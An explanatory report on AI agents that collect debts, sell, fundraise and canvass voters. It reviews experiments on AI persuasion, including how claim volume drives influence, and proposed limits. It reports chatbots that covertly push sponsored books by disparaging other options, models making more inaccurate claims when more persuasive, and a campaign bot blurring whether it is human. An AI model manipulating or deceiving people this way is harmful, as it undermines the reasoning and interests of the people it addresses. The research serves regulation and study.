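# Limits on AI agents that negotiate, sell or persuade: the evidence on text, voice and video, and the rules proposed

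## What do AI agents that negotiate or persuade do, and how is their influence measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps. Some agents do this through conversation, trying to get a person or another agent to buy something, pay a debt, give to a charity, back a candidate or accept a price. Current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can respond to whatever the other side says instead of following a script.

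Zoey, an AI caller that the South African debt-collection company Nutun presented in June 2026, is a fairly typical case. It phones people who have fallen behind on a debt, checks their identity, and negotiates and concludes a payment plan with no human on the line. Cline (2026), in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, reported that the system estimates beforehand how likely the person is to pay and how much they can afford, and adjusts its tone during the call. It passes complicated cases to a human, with a summary. In the month before the launch, Zoey made over 1.8 million calls and collected almost 7 million rand. Most of those calls must have been very short or unanswered, because Nutun estimated about 90,000 attempts and 230 hours of talk for one day, which is about nine seconds per attempt.

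Such a call involves more parties than the two who speak. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the counterpart is the person or agent it tries to persuade or bargains with. The deployer puts the agent into use, and the developer trained the underlying model. One organisation can hold several of these roles. When Zoey collects debts that Nutun owns, Nutun is both principal and deployer. It is not the developer, because it combined existing language models with its own collections analytics. When Nutun collects for a bank, the bank is the principal and Nutun is still the deployer. The debtor is the counterpart in both cases, and may not know how many firms are involved.

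### Where these agents are at work

Nutun planned to deploy Zoey, its AI debt collector, in the United Kingdom in November 2026 and in the United States around February 2027 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*). Sales chat reaches far more people. Amazon reported in October 2026 that over 400 million customers had used its conversational assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the previous twelve months (Modern Retail, 2026, *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping*).

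In procurement, the agent negotiates with suppliers for the buyer. Pactum says Walmart has used its bots to obtain longer payment terms from thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Pactum (2026) also names the drug company AstraZeneca as a user. Charities and universities use AI agents to raise money. The American firm Givzey (2026) assigns each of its agents 1,000 donors, whom the agent contacts by text, email, video avatar and robot-written notes. By March 2026 the firm put the total raised at more than $10 million and the largest single gift at $100,000.

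Political campaigns use agents to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that one Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million messages before the American midterm elections of November 2026, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. The campaign supplies speeches and policy material, and the vendor instructs the agent to draw on that material rather than the open web. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained that a human usually writes and sends the first message, and the agent takes over once the voter replies.

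Nearly all these numbers come from firms that sell or run the agents. They are decent evidence that the agents are widely used, but they don't reliably show that the conversations changed what anyone thought or did.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, a neutral term here, is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes a benign form, rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias. Deception is the special case in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion in this scheme, because it forcibly narrows a person's options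 instead of changing how the person thinks about them.

A pressure tactic attaches a penalty or discomfort to refusing, pausing or leaving, and it can overlap with the other categories. If a debt collector correctly explains that paying 500 rand a month will clear the debt by June, that is rational persuasion. If the collector falsely adds that a court date is already fixed, that is deception, and it is also a pressure tactic because it makes hanging up feel dangerous. A collector who truthfully mentions a deadline five times in one call, and rings again the next morning, applies pressure without lying. Whether such honest pressure amounts to manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, which is contested. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself. They read the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where these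 cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

### What distinguishes one channel from another

The channel is the medium of the conversation, which can be text, voice, or video with a visible speaker. Channels differ in how fast replies come, whether both parties are present at the same time, which vocal and facial cues they carry, and whether they leave a record the counterpart can reread.

| Channel | Speed of reply | Both present at once | Vocal and facial cues | Record for the counterpart |
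|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message or email | Seconds to days | Not necessarily | None | Yes, it stays on the phone or in the inbox |
| Live text chat | Seconds or less | Usually | None | Usually, at least during the chat |
| Phone call | Immediate | Yes | Voice | Rarely |
| Live video with an avatar | Immediate | Yes | Voice and face | Rarely |

Speed matters together with length, because the two determine throughput, the number of words a speaker delivers in a given time. In text, an AI agent's throughput has almost no upper limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Throughput is much more limited in speech, because 294 words take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace, and few people on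 the phone will listen to a stranger for that long without interrupting. Deployers can also slow an agent down, on purpose or as a side effect. Vector Political has a second bot check each reply before sending it, which delays the answer.

A voter can leave a text unanswered for an hour, look something up, or ask a spouse. On a call, silence is awkward, and the voter has to respond immediately or hang up. That gives an agent more opportunity to use pressure tactics, though the voter can also easily end the conversation.

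Text conversations leave both the voter and the campaign with a record. The voter can check a claim later on their phone, and the campaign of Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, receives every individual chat with a summary and a score. Phone calls put the other person at more of a disadvantage, because they normally have only their memory of what the caller promised, while the deployer may keep a recording.

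Voice and face are supposed to matter mainly through social presence, the sense of dealing with a real, attentive person. Vendors' anecdotes don't establish whether social presence helps or hurts an agent. A partner at Vector Political described a woman who knew she was texting with a "digital assistant" and who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told it about her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. So text alone can produce considerable intimacy. Nutun's operations chief told Mzekandaba that debtors often find it easier to promise payment to Zoey because a machine spares them embarrassment, which would make less human presence an advantage. Both accounts come from interested parties, and experiments are needed to settle the question.

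### How researchers measure influence

Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more than those who don't. The higher spending may well have come before they used the assistant, since people who shop a lot have more occasion to try one. Nutun's statement that humans and AI together collect 20% to 50% more than either alone has a similar problem. The company says the AI takes the simple cases and humans take the complex ones, so comparing their results would partly compare different debtors.

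Random assignment solves this. If chance alone decides who talks to the persuader, the groups start out alike on average, including in respects that nobody thought to measure, and a sufficiently large difference afterwards must come from the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments on political attitudes in this way:

1. Each participant read a stance on British policy and rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
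2. A computer assigned the participant at random to a text conversation with an AI persuader, with a human persuader, or with a chatbot on a neutral, non-political topic.
3. They talked for two to ten turns, a turn being one message and its reply. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the same stance again.

The neutral chat is the control conversation. People who answer a question twice often give a slightly different answer the second time, even without an argument in between, and the control group shows how large that drift is. If both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 57 and the control group ends at 52, the persuasive effect is 7 minus 2, or 5 percentage points.

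In the same experiments, 132 members of the public hired as persuaders achieved 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. Five points is therefore roughly what an untrained stranger can achieve in a short chat with someone who has agreed to take part. The figure is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. It would be the same if everybody moved five points or if one person in ten moved fifty, and someone who moves from 30 to 35 is still opposed. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many initial opponents became supporters, which is closer to what a campaign would want to know.

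The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group turn over information cards that favoured one option, much as the AI model was told to favour one. A five-point effect in that design would mean five points more than slanted reading material achieves. It should not be compared directly with a five-point effect measured against a non-political chat, which is the whole effect of being argued with.

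Unlike voters, participants in experiments are also paid to stay. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the agent. If those conversations moved people by five points on average (nobody has measured this), the average over everyone who got a text would shift by less than a tenth of a point. The vendor Convos scores each voter from 0 to 100, but the score is the software's estimate of how well disposed the voter is. Because voters don't supply the score themselves and there is no control group, a rising score would not demonstrate persuasion.

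All of this concerns attitudes, but not everyone whose attitude changes will form an intention to act, and not everyone who intends to act will spend money. Akbulut and colleagues measured these separately, asking participants first what they believed, then whether they would commit in principle, and then whether they would commit money. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so one percentage point in the share donated equals one penny per person. Earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, which was a reason not to infer giving from opinion.

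Debt collection illustrates the gap between promising to pay and paying. In early 2026 Nutun changed what its South African chief executive, Robert Amoils, called Zoey's "harshness". In some parts of the debt portfolio, this brought a bigger pipeline, slightly lower conversion and a better net result. "Pipeline" seems to mean agreed payments, and "conversion" the share of them that people then make. If so, the change led people to promise more payments but keep a slightly smaller share of those promises, and counting promises alone would have overstated the gain. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, an experiment that compared AI and human callers. They tracked how much of the late payment borrowers had repaid a year later, and whether those borrowers missed later instalments.

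The timing of the second measurement matters for attitudes too. Most studies measure attitudes immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured them again after five to ten months and found that most of the original shift had disappeared.

Bargaining needs a different measure, because a supplier can accept worse terms without changing any opinion. The outcomes to measure are whether the parties reach a deal and how the price compares with each side's reservation price, the worst price that side would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $80, they have $20 to divide, and a skilled agent gets more of it for the side it represents.

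### Three families of constraint

Most of the rules that legislators and researchers have proposed for such agents fall into three groups, each based on an assumption about where the agents' influence comes from.

Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and perhaps who it works for. It is based on the assumption that people who know this will guard themselves better. Nutun says that debtors know Zoey is a bot, and Parsi's campaign tells voters at the start, but most American states do not require campaigns to do so. A demonstration bot that Convos showed CBS News introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team". When the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker, it described itself as a digital assistant.

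Bans on tactics forbid specific acts, such as lying, inventing deadlines or playing on guilt, no matter who does them. They are based on the assumption that the harm comes from identifiable acts that an inspector could find in a transcript. Zoey's adjustable harshness is hard to cover with such a ban, because a deployer can make a call harsher without adding any single sentence that a rule would prohibit.

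Interaction limits cap the length, speed, timing or frequency of an agent's contact with a person, or require pauses in it, without restricting what the agent says. A cooling-off period, during which a person can withdraw from an agreement without penalty, is a related measure. Such limits make sense if influence comes from the amount of contact, which can be large. Zoey made 1.8 million calls in a month and was working about 80,000 accounts, or about twenty attempts per account if both figures cover the same debtors. Vector Political says that 10% to 20% of the voters who answer its texts stay in the conversation for at least an hour. A cap on length would cut off those voters whether the agent was wearing them down or they were enjoying the conversation.

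## How persuasive is AI in written conversation, and why?

Most experiments on AI persuasion use text, and most of them concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set. Its experiments recruited 76,977 British adults and tested how well 19 language models could argue for a given side on 707 political issues.

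### How far a conversation moves people

On average, these conversations moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with its message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. When the researchers contacted GPT-4o's participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

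Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign can therefore build a persuasive agent without the cooperation of a leading developer.

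The AI's claims tended to be less accurate in the settings that made it more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, participants moved 15.9 points on average, and those who had started out opposed moved 26.5 points. Almost 30% of the AI's claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

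Arguing for a candidate can be harder than arguing for a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) puts it at 1.51 points, but Czarnek told Polskie Radio that it was 2.3. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. American voters may have had firmer opinions of Harris and Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots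 can persuade voters*, note that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. They estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

That comparison uses results from different experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The chatbot also had much more time. It typically wrote 614 words, while a one-minute video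 has room for perhaps 150. The result is still useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive per minute.

### AI against practised human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues brought in human competitors in their 2026 study, which comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Besides ordinary members of the public, they recruited three groups with a record of persuading others:

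- To find the best amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth.
- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.
- The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead.

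The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000. The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
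|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's 4.1-point lead over coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while the other figures pool several. The AI's own effect was about 13 points. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more facts, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

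The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader, because an average could hide a few exceptional ones. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI led on all ten issues, though its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue.

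The format probably favoured the AI. The human persuaders had to type everything during the conversation, because the platform disabled pasting and didn't let them write while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner would have paragraphs ready to send. Canvassers presumably do most of their work by speaking, and all the persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed. The researchers say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

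### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The 2026 study's most informative condition for anyone who wants to limit such agents tested whether the AI won because it could write so much so quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues built a slowed version of the AI, which usually sent 294 words at once, and gave it targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, based on the debaters' performance.

The delay was easy to impose, since the software could simply hold back each reply for a randomly varied time. Length was harder, because the models followed instructions about word count only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by changing the instruction every day:

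next day's target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words. Meeting that target in the second half would bring its overall average to 51. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

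When the AI was slowed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the unrestricted AI beat the debaters by 4.1 points in the same experiment. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, so the unrestricted AI's advantage didn't come from having more turns. It wrote far more in each turn. Multiplying the averages gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the slowed one.

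The condition limited message length and speed together, so the result doesn't show whether either limit alone would have had the same effect. The restricted AI was also still as persuasive as a coached champion and kept roughly 70% of the unrestricted version's effect, which suggests that a rule of this kind would weaken an agent without making it harmless.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI make more fact-checkable claims. "Rents in this city rose by 8% last year" would count as such a claim, but "renters deserve better" would not. Claim density, the number of these claims in one conversation, was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the slowed one.

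Participants' ratings of their conversation partner fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by almost 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the slowed AI seemed more human. If the AI's advantage had come mainly from warmth or rapport, we would expect the ratings of understanding and enjoyment to have fallen more than the other two.

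The researchers then plotted the persuasive effect of 13 groups of conversations, human and AI, against the average number of claims in each, on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89) and predicted the effect better than the number of words did. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

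The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of the variation in how individuals respond. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims itself, so something else that varies with it could account for part of the relationship.

The coached debaters don't fit very well either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, an increase of 54%, so they must have made only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. When the analysis includes the slowed AI, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the confidence interval just includes zero. Skilled humans may therefore persuade partly through something other than the number of claims they make.

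In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the use of facts directly by giving models one of eight sets of instructions at random. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two techniques that campaigners regard well, did worse than the simple instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens, while moral reframing ties the argument to that person's values.

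Lin and colleagues did the reverse, telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. AIhub describes these chatbots as far less persuasive, but the results for vote choice are more mixed. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. Removing facts made no statistically significant difference to vote choice for the chatbots supporting his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or either of the two candidates in Poland.

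Chen and colleagues reused the 2025 instruction to argue using facts word for word and found no overall gain. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 slightly but cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 to 13 percentage points. They didn't establish why. So facts generally help, but telling a model to use more of them doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

The accuracy of the claims seems to matter much less than their number. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims (R² = 0.75) predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

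Falsehood doesn't itself make a model more persuasive. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors are more likely a by-product of making many claims. A researcher told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that anyone who needs enough facts will eventually run out of good ones. An agent that made as many claims, all true, would probably persuade about as well, so a ban on lying would protect people from false beliefs more than from influence.

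Researchers don't yet know why more claims persuade more, and Hackenburg and colleagues' data don't distinguish between the possible explanations. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. This last possibility is the most worrying because it comes close to bypassing a person's reasoning.

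### Do dialogue and personal data help?

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In May 2024 they used GPT-4 to try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration and school teaching. Participants received a generic message, a message tailored to their personal details, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. All four shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

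This conflicts with the 2025 British results. Argyle and colleagues' experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they should have detected a 3-point advantage for conversation. Differences in models, countries and issues may explain some of the conflict.

Another possible reason is that their conversations added little new material. The researchers checked that the core arguments were largely the same in all four conditions, and in the motivational interviews the AI offered no new information. In the British experiments, a participant who talked for seven turns probably met many more claims than one who read 200 words. If this explanation is right, dialogue persuades mainly because it lets the AI say more, and the back-and-forth itself adds little. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing a long conversation with a static text that contains the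 same claims.

Campaigns have long tried to fit messages to individual voters, but profiling people and writing for each of them is expensive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that language models could remove this expense. They also note the main theoretical doubt, which is that tailoring helps only if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message, and some researchers dispute that they do.

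The first experiments produced conflicting results on whether tailoring political messages to their readers makes them more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 users' personal data and found that its tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive, in the statistical sense, than its generic ones. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that this result should be interpreted cautiously, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

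Given the much larger 2025 study, the disagreement looks mostly like one about the size of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. They put people's initial opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such data, and used the data to choose between draft replies. The training data also covered characteristics such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than 1 point. The gain is probably real, but it is too small for Argyle and colleagues' experiments to have detected.

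Personalisation may matter more for some outcomes than others. Lin and colleagues found that in Poland, a chatbot for the centrist candidate Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to vote. This gain disappeared when the chatbot did not personalise its arguments, but the effect on vote choice did not differ significantly with and without personalisation.

Two features of these experiments limit how far the small average effect applies to commercial agents. First, even a "non-personalised" chatbot reads and answers what the person writes, so the comparison measures only what a profile adds to that. Second, the profiles contained little information, while a deployer may have years of purchase records or a full repayment history. The experiments did not test what an agent could do with such data.

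### Donations, and what remains months later

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's advantage extends to raising money by comparing the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants who talked to the AI gave the charity an average of 21.3 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group did, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

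The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more. The researchers instructed it to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that conversations packed with general information shift attitudes well but are less effective at getting people to act.

Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The gaps were biggest for helping people plan how to act and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did, because someone who has just been convinced may rate everything about the conversation highly.

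A threefold advantage is large, but only £1 was at stake, and it was a bonus from the study. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36. People need less persuasion to part with a windfall than to hand over their bank details, and the experiment doesn't show how well the AI would persuade them to hand over bank details.

In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the same issues five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. The researchers saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, which might have been expected because long,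 rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions that people have examined less tend not to last as well.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

How much the fading matters depends on what the agent is used for. A campaign that talks to voters ten months before an election would lose most of the effect by election day. It would do better to wait or to talk to them again, though it is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Fading matters less to a fundraiser or seller, because people pay while the effect is strongest.

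### Who talks to a chatbot for 14 minutes?

All these participants had signed up for a paid study. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside such studies, people mostly choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI, hear many competing messages, and can ignore any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in both of their studies. In 2026 they wrote that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

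An AI agent can persuade only the people who talk to it, and only 1.7% of those who received Ace Parsi's campaign texts did. Even if the agent moved each of them by 10 points, the average effect across all recipients would be 0.17 points. An advertisement that every recipient watched would have a larger effect if it moved them by just 0.2 points.

However, people in the experiments stayed longer than they had to. In 2025, participants could collect their fixed fee after two turns and leave, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Vector Political's hour-long text conversations, if the firm's account is accurate, also suggest that people will stay. Few people seem to start such a conversation, but those who do often seem willing to continue. They probably also differ from paid volunteers, and nobody has measured whether they are easier or harder to persuade.

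The objection is strongest for unsolicited political messages, which most people have no reason to answer. It is weaker when the other person wants something from the conversation, such as a debtor who needs a payment plan or a shopper with a question. It is also weaker for general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, sometimes about politics.

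## How far can an AI sales agent steer what people buy?

When shoppers ask an AI assistant for a recommendation, the assistant controls much of what they read about each option. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much influence this gives a seller.

In the experiment, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive after the study. The catalogue had 5,495 popular titles priced from $2.99 to $10. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

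One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot. Chance decided which of five leading models it ran on: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. For each request, it retrieved five books, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. The four groups differed in what the chatbot did with the sponsored book:

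- **Placement:** the sponsored book came first, but every book had its neutral catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the model wrote the descriptions itself, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the model pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
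- **Hidden persuasion:** the model had to push the sponsored book without anyone noticing, and to keep all descriptions similar in length.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
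| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, so about a third of the participants took a sponsored book because of what the model wrote. The five models did not differ significantly, so a seller could probably get a similar result with any of them. However, in the two unlabelled persuasion conditions the models were told that participants had consented to being deceived, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would hide a sponsorship as readily in a real shop.

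The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat. Even a fall of 15 points would have left the share at 46%, far above the 26.8% for placement alone. The comparison is also slightly weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the labelled condition in February 2026, about two weeks after finishing the unlabelled one.

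### What the chatbots wrote

Salvi and colleagues had three AI models check the book descriptions in all 1,207 persuasive conversations for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three models agreed. In the ordinary persuasion condition, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also tied sponsored books to the shopper's own tastes 65 percentage points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average.

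The agents also talked down the books without a sponsor. Caveats and lukewarm language were 55 points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and differed by only 3 points between sponsored and unsponsored books.

Talking down the other books seems to have swayed shoppers more than praising the sponsored ones. Conversations with more caveats about the other books were the most likely to end with the shopper choosing a sponsored book, followed by those with flatter descriptions of the other books and those that stressed personal fit. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Shoppers with vague tastes, for example, might have led the model to add more caveats and also been easier to steer.

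In political persuasion, the number of checkable claims predicted how far people moved, and personal data added less than half a point. But with book recommendations, personal fit was one of the better predictors, and the language about sponsored books was less analytical than the language about the others. This makes some sense, because a book recommendation is mostly a judgement about fit, and the shopper has just told the chatbot what they like. Most shoppers also know little about the five books on the screen, while most voters have heard something about political issues such as immigration.

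A rule against this kind of steering is hard to write because a chatbot can give a good book a lukewarm description without saying anything false. An inspector who read only that description would find nothing wrong. To see the bias, the inspector would have to compare how the chatbot described all five books.

Hiding the persuasion reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, still 13.8 percentage points higher than with placement. Most of the drop is associated with changes in the text. Flat descriptions of the other books almost disappeared, as we would expect when the model has to write about the same amount for each.

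A chatbot's manner may matter less than how it presents the options. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combined personality did not affect donation decisions, though with about 45 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. People who met a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and trusted it less, yet tended to give more. This suggests that neither sellers nor regulators can judge an agent's effect from how much people like it.

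### Did shoppers notice?

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of these picks that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% noticed a bias and about 80% of their picks were right, which gives the score of 17.9%.

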